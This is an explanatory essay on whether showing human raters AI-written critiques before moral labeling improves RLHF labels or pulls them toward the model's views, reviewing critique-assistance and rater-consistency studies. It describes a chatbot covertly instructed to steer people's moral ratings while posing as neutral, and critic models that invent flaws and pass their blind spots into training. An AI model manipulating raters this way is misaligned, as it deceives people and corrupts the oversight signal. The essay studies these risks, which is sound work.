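# Showing Raters AI-Generated Considerations or Critiques Before Moral Labeling

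## What does it mean to show raters AI comments before a moral rating?

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called *raters*, to judge AI responses, and use those judgments to train or test models. A *moral label* is a rater's recorded judgment of whether, or how far, a response is ethically acceptable. Researchers have proposed having a model show the rater something about the response before she records this label, such as a fact, a reason she may have overlooked, an alleged flaw, or the model's own rating. This can be the model that wrote the response or a second one. *Assistance* is anything a model shows the rater to help with the rating. Whether assistance makes moral labels better or mostly pulls them toward the model's own views is an open question.

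Suppose a chatbot user's mother has dementia and keeps asking when her husband will come home. He is dead, and she once asked the family never to lie to her. The chatbot advises the user to say he is at work, and adds that doctors always recommend this. A rater must then score how ethical the reply is, from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (clearly fine).

### From one verdict to a trained model

Developers usually use a rater's score to change a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model.

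In the dementia case, the company sends the user's message (the prompt) to the chatbot and collects several replies. One is the advice to say that he is at work. Another might be to answer "You're missing Dad. Tell me about him", which avoids the lie without breaking the news of his death again. The rater scores the replies or picks the best one, and other raters do the same for thousands of other prompts. The company then trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, which is higher for the kind of reply that raters favored. The chatbot then produces new replies, the reward model scores them without any rater needing to see them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

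The standard way to fit the reward model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes, is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It ties the rewards r(A) and r(B) of two replies to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the reply without the lie. If this pair were the only data, the fitted gap in reward between the two replies would be ln(60/40), about 0.41. If every rater first read a comment from a model and 15 more chose that reply, the gap would be ln(75/25), about 1.10, and training would push harder toward replies like it. The gap would be the same whether those 15 raters noticed a broken promise or the comment just sounded authoritative to them.

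Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and there are reasons to worry about it even without AI comments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, fatigue and interface design among the things that change human judgments, and a panel of model comments is part of interface design. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that distortions in a rater's condition during labeling persist through the reward model into the trained system.

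### Why anyone would help the rater

People cannot check everything that models now write, because there is far too much of it and some outputs are too long or too hard for the rater. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), working at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation, argued in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that raters need AI assistance. A rater who doesn't check carefully rewards answers that look good, and the model may then learn to produce answers with flaws that people reliably miss. Their remedy assumes that judging the assistance is easier than judging the original output, as when verifying a bug that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it.

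The dementia reply has this kind of flaw. A rater working quickly can miss the word "always". Once a comment points it out, she should be able to check in a few minutes, using published guidance, whether doctors are really unanimous. In the OpenAI experiments, people who were given model-written critiques of text summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who weren't.

There is some evidence that people overlook moral content too. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compared models with human annotators at spotting moral content in written posts. An independent expert reviewed selected posts where the models had found much more of it than the humans, and agreed with the models' labels in most cases. This is a reason to try showing raters what a model has noticed, but it doesn't show how often raters miss things, because the researchers chose posts where the models and humans disagreed. Spotting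 moral language in a post is also a different task from deciding whether a piece of advice is wrong.

### What the rater might see

Forms of assistance differ in how much of the judging the model does before the rater starts. The table lists them from least to most leading, with an example of each for the dementia reply.

| Form | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| Retrieved evidence | Passages from dementia-care guidance on lying to patients, with links and no comment |
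| Open question | "What did the mother want from her family, and does it still count?" |
| Consideration | "A request never to be lied to may still matter after the person has forgotten making it." |
| Critique | "The reply claims that doctors always recommend this. Professional opinion is divided, so the user may mistake a contested choice for medical routine." |
| Arguments for both sides | "For: the truth would make her grieve afresh each time she hears it. Against: the lie breaks an explicit request, and other answers could comfort her." |
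| Suggested verdict with reasons | "2 out of 5. The reply makes a false medical claim and passes over the mother's request, though its aim of sparing her pain is a good one." |

A *consideration* is a reason relevant to the verdict, shown to the rater without a verdict. A *critique* describes an alleged flaw in the response. Assistance is *one-sided* when the comments give arguments for only one verdict and *two-sided* when they give arguments for both.

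Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a similar ladder at Google DeepMind for raters who checked facts in AI-written sentences. The versions ran from search results alone, to quoted evidence, to the model's reasoning, and then to its judgment and a confidence score. Quoted evidence helped the raters most, while versions that combined a judgment with reasoning or confidence made them worse on sentences the model had got wrong. It is debatable where two-sided arguments belong on such a ladder. They give the rater two verdicts, but opposing ones, and Jain and colleagues counted their debate format among the less leading ones.

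The order is also only a rough guide to influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while pushing people's ratings of an immoral event up if they had started low and down if they had started high. They told it to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, and never to state the direction. Judged by form alone, this would fall in the second-mildest row of the table. Evidence can also steer raters, through the choice of which passages to retrieve.

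### Ways a comment can go wrong

Five terms name the main ways in which assistance can spoil a label.

- *Anchoring* is the pull of the first answer seen on the answer finally given. A rater who reads "2 out of 5" before she has thought about the mother may end up nearer to 2 than she would have on her own, even if she rejects the reasons printed beside it.
- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. A rater shows it if the comment tells her that the reply follows medical consensus and she never opens the linked guidance, which contradicts the claim.
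- *Over-reliance* means doing worse with assistance than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. If 60% of raters working alone catch the false claim about doctors, and only 45% do after reading a comment that calls the reply accurate, the group is over-relying.
- *Steering* is a change in verdicts that depends on which side the model argues and not on the merits of the item. Raters who read a defense of the kind lie might average 4 and raters who read an attack on it might average 2, although the reply in front of them is the same.
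- *Homogenization* is a fall in disagreement among raters because they all saw the same model's comments. Ten raters working alone might spread from 1 to 5 over the lie, and after reading one critique they might cluster at 2, so that the data no longer show that people disagree about it.

Automation bias, over-reliance and homogenization can occur together or separately. Automation bias is a habit of deferring to the machine, which does no harm on items where the machine is right, while over-reliance is a measured loss. A good assistant may well encourage the habit, since checking its output seldom turns up an error. *Confirmation bias* (2025) considers judges who see the output of an AI they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and describes giving them meaningful help as a non-trivial problem. Homogenization can happen without any rater making an identifiable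 mistake. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labeling tasks, the distribution of labels moved toward the model's when annotators saw its suggestions.

### The central difficulty

A comment that reveals a flaw the rater missed is also an argument from the system whose values the label will shape. The chatbot or a closely related model writes the critique of the dementia reply. The critique changes some raters' labels, the labels set the reward gap, and the reward gap changes the next chatbot. If the first model gives too little weight to a promise made to someone who has forgotten it, its comments will probably leave the promise out, and the labels will seem to confirm that the promise doesn't matter much. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to answer and to criticize, so that the critic would have any information the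 answerer had about its mistakes. The drawback for moral questions is that the critic is likely to share the answerer's blind spots too.

Factual claims can be checked against an *answer key*, an independent standard for scoring a label as right or wrong. Published guidance comes close to providing one for the claim that doctors always recommend the lie, but there is none for whether the lie wrongs the mother. That makes the reply, at least in part, a *contested item*, one on which careful raters who know the facts still disagree. The argument that checking a flaw is easier than finding it clearly applies to the word "always", but it is much less clear what checking would mean for the claim that her old request outweighs her present comfort.

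One response is that the human verdict is the standard on such questions. Jain and colleagues write that human preferences define a slice of data where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. On that view, a comment that changes a rater's mind about the lie can't be correcting her, so any change in her rating looks like contamination.

But this assumes that the unassisted label expresses a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion and build preferences on the spot from contextual cues, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority's harm classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So a tired rater's unassisted label is a weak standard too. Jain and colleagues' claim is most plausible for what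 people would conclude after thinking a case through, but a comment can either prompt that thinking or replace it, and the recorded rating looks the same either way.

### No direct trial

The most direct test would take raters whose moral labels are used to train an AI, randomly show a model's considerations to some of them, and compare the two groups' labels. No such trial seems to have been published as of late 2026, so the evidence has to come from similar tasks, each of which lacks some part of this design.

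The closest example in practice is OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four chatbot replies to each of up to 20 value-laden prompts. After each ranking, they scored six ready-made criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The data come from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey that informed the company's written rules for how its models should behave. Hitzig and colleagues concede that the ready-made criteria "may anchor responses", but they did not randomize who saw them. Because the criteria came after each ranking, they could not have affected the ranking for that prompt, though they could have influenced later ones.

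Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, collected moral ratings for a benchmark. Raters scored how acceptable various actions were in a pictured situation, from 1 to 5, and the interface asked them to reconfirm whenever a model's score differed from theirs by a point or more. That happened for 5,284 of 21,977 scenarios, and raters changed 366 of those ratings (6.9%), a mildly reassuring result. However, no comparison group was asked to reconfirm without a model's disagreement, so some of the changes may be ordinary second thoughts. A request to reconfirm is also a much weaker influence than a written critique.

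Other experiments study moral persuasion in detail but collect no labels for training. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed a judgment on trolley-type dilemmas after reading a model's counterarguments, but no comparison group read counterarguments from humans. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compares people's conformity to human moral judgments, AI judgments without reasons, and AI judgments with reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) varied both the decision an AI advisor recommended and the values it appealed to. The task in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) looks more like a rater's: 800 American crowdworkers each read a model's reasoning and verdict on one moral scenario, then reported whether they saw an error and how far they agreed. But the workers were judging the model's own verdict and had no separate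 comment to help them.

How well these findings transfer to the dementia reply depends partly on the task. Someone in a dilemma study usually reports her own view of what is right, once or a few times. A rater judges advice given to a stranger, usually under a company's written guidelines, and may do so hundreds of times a week. That repetition could make her either more resistant to a model's comments or quicker to accept them.

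## Do AI critiques help raters find flaws they would have missed?

The clearest evidence that AI critiques help raters comes from experiments on flaws that someone other than the rater could verify, such as a false claim that doctors "always" recommend the lie. Raters who saw model-written critiques found more real flaws in summaries and in answers about climate change, and a model critic caught more bugs in code than paid reviewers did. The same critics also alleged flaws that didn't exist. All of these experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, so the results are early.

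### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues worked with summaries that answer a question about a passage, such as what the setting of a story is. They started with a GPT-3-style language model and trained it to imitate summaries written by paid raters. The raters then marked which of the model's summaries had flaws, wrote critiques of the flawed ones, and judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and useful. The researchers added each batch to the training data and repeated the cycle. In one example, a summary placed a story about a "king Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

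In the main experiment, raters wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could and scored it from 1 to 7. Some raters did this alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques by the model, ordered by its own estimate of their helpfulness, and could click to copy any of them into their list. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing the task honestly, and from the same person deliberately including a flaw that was hard to spot.

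AI assistance lowered raters' scores as well as raising the number of critiques by 50%. Raters working alone criticized 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average score of 5.6, while assisted raters criticized 78% and gave an average of 4.9. But these figures don't show whether assisted raters read more carefully or accepted bad critiques, since either would lead to more critiques and lower scores.

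Each writer of a misleading summary noted the flaw they had planted, so the researchers could check whether other raters found it. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without AI critiques and 45% of the time with them (±5 points each). The writers also judged whether the critiques that other raters recorded were valid, and they accepted a similar share from unassisted raters (73%) and assisted raters (71%).

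This is good evidence that the critic exposed real flaws, although more than half of the planted ones still went unnoticed. Assisted raters also made more mistakes in total, because they recorded more critiques and a nearly constant share were invalid. They recorded 0.96 valid critiques per summary, against 0.62 for raters working alone, and by the same figures invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Invalid critiques do the most harm when they lower the score of a sound answer. We can't tell how often that happens from the misleading summaries, because every one of them had a flaw.

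Assisted raters also searched less themselves. They adopted about as many critiques from the model as unassisted raters found, which implies that they wrote roughly half as many of their own as unassisted raters did. They edited only 15% of the model critiques they adopted. In an earlier run, raters found 0.74 critiques per summary without assistance, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight, spending about six minutes in each case. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor problems, usually omissions. The gains for serious errors and for inaccuracies were smaller.

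RLHF usually requires raters to choose between two replies, and the results for this task were weaker. Saunders and colleagues had tried it first. They used the joint verdict of five unassisted raters as the standard and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques did. Model-written critiques made raters faster, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers dropped the task because detecting any effect took so much labeling. The choice of standard may partly explain the weak result. If a critique reveals a flaw that most people miss, a rater who acts on it will disagree with the five who missed it and be marked wrong.

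The approach assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer, but this assumption also got little support. If it were true, we would expect raters to agree more often about which of two critiques is better than about which of two summaries is better. They agreed about 75% of the time in both cases. This doesn't refute the assumption, because ranking two critiques is harder than checking whether one of them is true.

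### Detecting a flaw without being able to explain it

A critique can help only if the model can put the flaw into words. To measure how far that falls short of what a model can detect, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries for the same question and chose between them in two ways:

1. The model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate.
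2. The model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

Raters then judged the summaries chosen using the model's bare estimates to be better than those chosen using its critiques, even though a person had checked the critiques. The gap was about the same for small and large models, so there was no sign that scale alone would close it. Among the artificial tasks, the estimates also worked better on a logic puzzle, but critiques worked better on six-digit addition and on reading-comprehension questions, where a program could check every alleged error.

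The researchers suggest that part of the difference may arise because a model recognizes a particular person's writing style and has learned that this person's summaries tend to be faulty. Its estimate would then be accurate even if it had found no flaw in the text to point out.

The same gap could arise with the dementia reply. Suppose the model rates the reply as very likely flawed but can only write a weak critique about its tone. If the labeling team shows the rater the model's estimate, she can't check it, and it works much like a suggested verdict. If the team shows her only the critique, she may reject it, rightly, and conclude that the reply is fine.

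### Bugs that people inserted and bugs that the critic invented

A later OpenAI team trained its critic by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes this critic, CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on answers, mainly computer code.

To train the critic, contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's training data inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked their own explanation alongside several model critiques of the altered code. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained the critic against it, much as companies train chatbots.

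The known bug therefore served as an answer key during training as well as in the tests. Contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and the researchers suspect that the lower agreement was the reason. Training a critic of moral reasoning this way would require a supply of flaws in moral reasoning that people agree on.

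CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases. An earlier rater had already noticed these natural errors, so this set was easier for people and may understate what a critic adds on errors that people miss.

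CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. To control this, the researchers sampled 28 critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticized

where λ sets how much they value length. A high λ gives long critiques that miss less and invent more, while a low λ gives short ones that are more reliable and less complete. McAleese and colleagues write that they don't know which balance would produce the best labels.

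Human-model teams, in which contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone and caught about as many real ones. This is probably because the contractors started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they often kept unchanged or deleted, and they less often added their own. Deleting comments removed some of the invented bugs, but contractors seldom added a bug that CriticGPT had missed. The teams still reported more false or trivial problems than people working without a critic. The contractors could run the code and look things up in the manual.

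### Answers in ordinary prose

To test critiques beyond code, McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with programming. When the critic alleged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without a critique rated them that poorly only 6% of the time.

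The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates the benefit. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. Nobody checked independently whether the problems were real, so a contractor who believed a false critique would count as having found a flaw. The researchers warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make the trained model worse. Many scattered mistakes by individual raters cancel out across thousands of labels, but a mistake that every rater picks up from the same critic doesn't.

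*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with a better, though small, answer key. Raters with relevant education, recruited in 2023, judged answers that language models gave to 300 questions about climate change. They scored each answer on eight qualities, including clarity, accuracy, completeness and how well it conveyed scientific uncertainty. For each quality, GPT-4 wrote a comment on whether the answer met the standard and supported its objections about content with quotations from Wikipedia.

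To test whether this help exposed real problems, the researchers wrote 30 examples, each with one particular problem. Three raters looked at each example, and a majority found the problem in 77% of the examples with assistance and 60% without it, a difference of about five examples. Much of the improvement may have come from the quotations, as it did from quoted evidence in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments.

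Bulian and colleagues also counted the problems that different groups of raters reported in GPT-4's answers. Raters who had never seen assistance reported the fewest, raters who were seeing it reported the most, and raters who had seen it only in earlier studies fell in between. The researchers take this as a sign that raters learn from assistance and keep some of the benefit without it. That is plausible, but this comparison had no answer key, so the raters may have learned either to notice real problems or just to report the kinds of problems GPT-4 reports. In either case, the ratings of people who have worked with an assistant before no longer show how people would rate without one.

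The researchers also report that raters who found a comment unhelpful tended to score the answer higher, and they infer that raters don't follow the assistance blindly. This shows that raters rejected some comments, but not whether they rejected the right ones, and the paper leaves open how often a false comment convinces a rater.

### Moral language and hate speech

Two studies come closer to moral labeling, but in both the right answers are harder to establish. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025), nine annotators examined 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccination. They identified which of six moral themes each tweet expressed, such as care and harm or liberty and oppression, and whom it presented as doing or receiving good or harm. GPT-4o proposed an answer and explained it, and annotators either ticked "yes" to agree or supplied their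 own answer. The paper reports an accuracy of 90.79% with explanations and 64.81% without them.

These figures measure how often annotators accepted GPT-4o's answers. The researchers counted an answer as correct when most annotators endorsed it, and those annotators had just read the answer and the model's reasoning. If GPT-4o proposed the same answers with and without explanations, as the description of the comparison suggests, the explanations can't have made the answers more accurate and only made people accept them more often. They may have helped annotators see why a correct answer was correct, or they may equally have persuaded annotators to accept wrong ones. All nine annotators said that the explanations were helpful and made the task easier, which is consistent with both possibilities. A separate panel that labeled the same tweets without seeing GPT-4o's answers would have helped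 to settle the question.

Islam and Goldwasser observed that GPT-4o was worse at recognizing tweets with no moral content. For example, it read a plain news item about the Pentagon's plan to require vaccination for all troops as a moral appeal to authority, with the Pentagon in a positive role. A rater who adopted such readings would find moral claims where the writer had made none.

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judge whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's rules. The moderators saw 800 posts alone, 800 with the general rule that each post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the post's own words that marked, for instance, the group under attack and the dehumanizing comparison. The tags made them 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, while the general rules did not change their speed. Neither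 kind of help changed accuracy significantly.

The explanations used tags from a human-annotated dataset because the researchers judged the best available system for generating them too unreliable. They put errors into a fifth of the cases to imitate a model's mistakes. The result shows how fairly good explanations affect moderators, and current models may or may not produce explanations that good. The answer key came from crowdworkers' labels, which the researchers adjusted to fit the platform's policy. They point out that platforms treat moderators' decisions as the truth, so when a moderator and the key disagree, it isn't obvious which is wrong.

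These explanations saved time but revealed nothing new, perhaps partly because of the material. In the experiment on summaries, the passages ran to a few thousand words and the researchers told raters to read only as much as they needed, so raters had a good chance of missing something. A hateful post is short, and a trained moderator can usually see the offending words at once.

### What carries over to moral rating

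The dementia reply is two sentences long, more like a post than a long passage, so a critic would save the rater little reading. The critic could still help her find three kinds of flaw that resemble those in the experiments.

- **Fact.** The false claim about doctors works like an inserted bug. Saunders and colleagues mention a related case, in which a rater doesn't recognize a word as a slur until a critique tells her.
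- **Reading.** The mother's request never to be lied to stands in the user's message and not in the reply, so a rater who concentrates on the reply may forget it. A critique can send her back to the text, as a critique of a summary sends the rater back to the passage.
- **Omission.** The reply doesn't mention the request at all. Omissions made up the largest part of what critics added in the experiment on summaries.

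Omission is the least secure of these, because calling something an omission assumes that it belonged in the answer. In a screenshot from the paper by Bulian and colleagues, the question is how much cows contribute to climate change, and GPT-4 criticizes the answer for leaving out ways to reduce their emissions, which wasn't part of the question. Most raters would probably agree that advice about this family should at least mention the mother's request, but that is already a moral judgment, even if it's an easy one.

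A better reply from the chatbot might describe medical opinion accurately, mention the request, and conclude that the mother's distress today matters more than what she asked for years ago. A critic could object that this gives the request too little weight. The writers of misleading summaries planted flaws in them, but researchers couldn't plant this kind of flaw without knowing how much weight is right. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT could run the code before deciding whether to delete a comment, but a rater has no similar way to check this objection.

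Saunders and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, noting that critiques may not make sense as a training signal on subjective tasks where raters have different preferences. They suggest that on such tasks a critic could instead show each rater many possible objections and let her pick out the ones that matter to her. If that worked, the critic would help different raters reach different labels, each closer to the rater's own considered view. Their experiments weren't designed to detect this effect, since they scored every rater's findings against the same planted flaws.

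## What counts as a mistake in a moral rating, and which mistakes can a model point out?

Researchers could score critiques of summaries and code against known flaws, but a team that wants comments to reduce errors in moral labels first has to decide what counts as an error.

The table shows four comments a model could write to try to correct a rater who gives the dementia reply 4 out of 5. Each addresses a different problem.

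| Problem | Comment | Where she can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | "The reply doesn't suggest changing the subject. It advises telling the mother that her husband is at work." | The reply |
| False premise | "Doctors don't always recommend this. Professional opinion is divided." | Published guidance |
| Oversight | "The mother once asked the family never to lie to her." | The user's message |
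| Weighing | "Her old request matters more than her comfort today." | No text or record settles it |

A misreading, a false premise and an oversight are mistakes in the ordinary sense, because people with opposed moral views could agree that they had happened. A rater who accepts kind lies and a rater who rejects all lies can both find the request in the user's message, but neither can point to anything that settles how much it should count. A rater who knows the facts, has the request in mind and still gives a 4 disagrees with the model, and calling that an error assumes that the model weighed the request correctly.

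Oversights are harder to classify than the table suggests, because whether the comment corrects one depends on the rater. A rater who skimmed the user's message learns something from the comment. Another may have read the request and decided that the illness had changed what the family owed her, so the comment only adds emphasis. If both raters drop from 4 to 2, their labels look the same, and the team can tell the cases apart only if it asked the raters beforehand what they had taken into account.

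Correcting a plain mistake may not change the label either. A rater can learn that doctors disagree and keep her 4 because she had based it on the kindness of the lie. So an unchanged label doesn't show that the rater ignored a good comment.

### Why safety raters disagree

Research on safety labeling draws similar lines. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide disagreement among people who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe into three kinds:

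- **Operational failure:** raters misunderstand the task or carry it out wrongly.
- **Policy ambiguity:** the wording of the safety rules leaves room for interpretation.
- **Value pluralism:** raters hold different views about what is harmful.

Operational failure requires better training and quality control, ambiguity requires clearer rules, and pluralism requires a discussion of how to accommodate the different views.

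Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people's explanations of their own decisions are often unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a small model to each rater's past labels. A language model first marks which concepts from a fixed list occur in each conversation, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. An algorithm then searches for short rules that reproduce the rater's labels, such as "unsafe if these two concepts occur together". If no rule applies, the conversation is labeled safe. As a test, they fit rules to the labels that five language models gave to chatbot answers about drugs and weapons. The rules correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels not used to fit them.

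The researchers then used DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 people had rated every conversation, and safety experts had provided reference labels. For each person, the researchers looked for rules that didn't appear in a model of the experts' labels.

Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Their task was to judge the chatbot's response, so the researchers counted this as an operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such responses safe, but the policy was unclear about them, and the researchers classed these cases as ambiguity. They compared demographic groups to look for pluralism. In one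 conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot later changed the subject with a friendly remark about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Oesterling and colleagues give examples of each of these patterns but don't report what share of all disagreement each accounts for. They also concede that their method shows which raters disagree and about what, but not why. For example, a rater who flags every conversation with a hostile user may have misunderstood the task, or she may think that a calm, friendly answer to such a user is itself harmful. The second reason is close to the objections that the researchers attribute to ambiguity.

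Ambiguity is a gap in the rules, so it doesn't match any of the four problems in the table. The rater hasn't misread the reply or missed a fact. If raters see a model's comment that changing the subject is acceptable, those who accept it will start applying a rule that nobody at the company has adopted. It would be better to use the model to report the gap to the people who write the policy.

### When a rater disagrees with herself

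Ghafouri and colleagues studied raters who contradicted their own earlier ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases by features such as topic, reply quality and the pattern of scores.

| Type | Share of the 44 cases | Example |
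|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real opinion to report | 57% (25) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot, from whatever stands out | 32% (14) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 9% (4) | A reply that only repeated the user's words received 47 and 1 |
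| Genuine but unsettled view | 2% (1) | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person received 63 and 85 |

These are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. In a wider search of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The sorting also depends on the researchers' own view of which topics could support a real opinion, which is probably why they classed every inconsistent rating of small talk as a non-attitude. Inconsistent ratings on value-laden topics were mostly constructed preferences, so a team should expect the same in moral labeling.

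A comment could help with some of these cases. For example, "The reply only repeats the question" would correct the person who gave the echo a 47. But the neutral answer about Kanye West could fairly be called balanced or evasive, and the rater's score probably depended on which description occurred to her. A model that suggests one of these descriptions may well determine the score. Comments are therefore likely to strongly influence raters whose opinions are unsettled, and those are also the cases where it is hardest to say that a comment corrects a mistake.

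Inconsistent ratings may not cancel out across many raters. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful users' requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. This gap doesn't prove that careless raters are too lenient, because someone who calls nearly everything extremely harmful will also look very consistent.

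Few teams could repeat this kind of check on their own data. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported whether annotators gave the same answers a second time. One practitioner interviewed for that study thought such checks were especially important for subjective tasks, because people's understanding of what they are rating changes as they work. On that view, some scores change because annotators have learned.

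### Applying a policy or recording an opinion

What a comment may legitimately do depends on the purpose of the label. Suppose the company's written policy includes the rule "Advice to deceive someone who has asked for honesty scores no higher than 2." A rater who gives the dementia reply a 4 because she finds the lie kind has made a mistake, even though it is a mistake about how to weigh kindness against honesty. The company had already decided that, and her job was to apply its decision. A comment that quotes the rule corrects her in the same way as one that points to a sentence in the reply.

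This works only where the rule settles the case. A policy to "respect the wishes of vulnerable people" doesn't specify whether to follow the mother's current wishes or those she had before her illness. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying a vague policy often requires a moral choice. A model that interprets the phrase for the rater makes that choice for the company.

Now suppose the team wants to know what people think of the reply. Showing raters a comment that argues about how much the request should count is then like a pollster arguing with the people she interviews. Even a correct fact changes what the label measures. After reading that doctors disagree, the rater gives an informed opinion. That may be what the team wants if it is training a chatbot to give good advice, but not if it wants to predict how users will react when they first read the reply.

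The instruction to score "how ethical" a reply is from 1 to 5 doesn't specify whose judgment the team wants, so some raters may guess what the company would say and others may give their own view. The same comment from a model can look like a correction to one group and interference to the other.

### Can a rater be wrong about her own values?

Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved in training AI because people are "definitionally more accurate" about human preferences. They add that human values keep changing and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. They also suggest that there may not yet be a good way to collect reliable reference labels for moral reasoning.

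Only people can settle what people prefer, so it is reasonable to give them the final say on that. But an individual rating can still be mistaken. The person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 can't have reported one stable preference accurately each time. Ratings also depend on beliefs about medicine or about what the user wrote, and people have no special authority on those questions. If the label is supposed to represent a whole population, a model trained on thousands of ratings could predict the typical view better than a single rater whose view is unusual.

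A rater can still be wrong by her own standards if her label conflicts with what she values. The easiest case is an oversight. If she cares a great deal about promises but missed the mother's request, her 4 doesn't reflect her values, and she would probably say so once she noticed.

Mistakes in weighing are harder to show, but it can be done. Suppose the rater gives the dementia reply a 4 and gives a 2 to a reply that advises lying to a dying father who also asked for honesty. When she sees the two side by side, she can't name any difference that matters to her. At least one of the labels is then wrong by her own standard, although the comparison doesn't show which. A model could help by showing her the two cases together without saying how much honesty should count. This is a much more modest correction than "her old request matters more than her comfort today", because the standard comes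 from the rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw four signs of a genuine preference from survey research. The person gives the same answer at different times, gives it when the wording changes, acts in line with it, and holds related attitudes that fit. Approval after later reflection could be a fifth. A team could ask the rater a week later, without showing her the comment, whether she stands by her changed label. If she goes back to a 4, the comment probably swayed her only briefly. If she stays at 2, that is weaker evidence of a genuine preference than it seems, because persuasion can also last, as it did in the experiment with the chatbot ethics coach. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she had also read the best answer to the comment, and if raters who first saw the opposite comment settled on the same label.

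A rater's own standard can also be bad. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for AI advisers that help people follow their own principles, since such an adviser may become an echo chamber and some principles are unacceptable. A rater who believes that people with dementia are owed no honesty could pass every test of consistency and reflection. A company may have good reasons not to train on her labels, but it is then applying its own policy, and it should say so rather than call her view an error.

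### How good models are at supplying considerations

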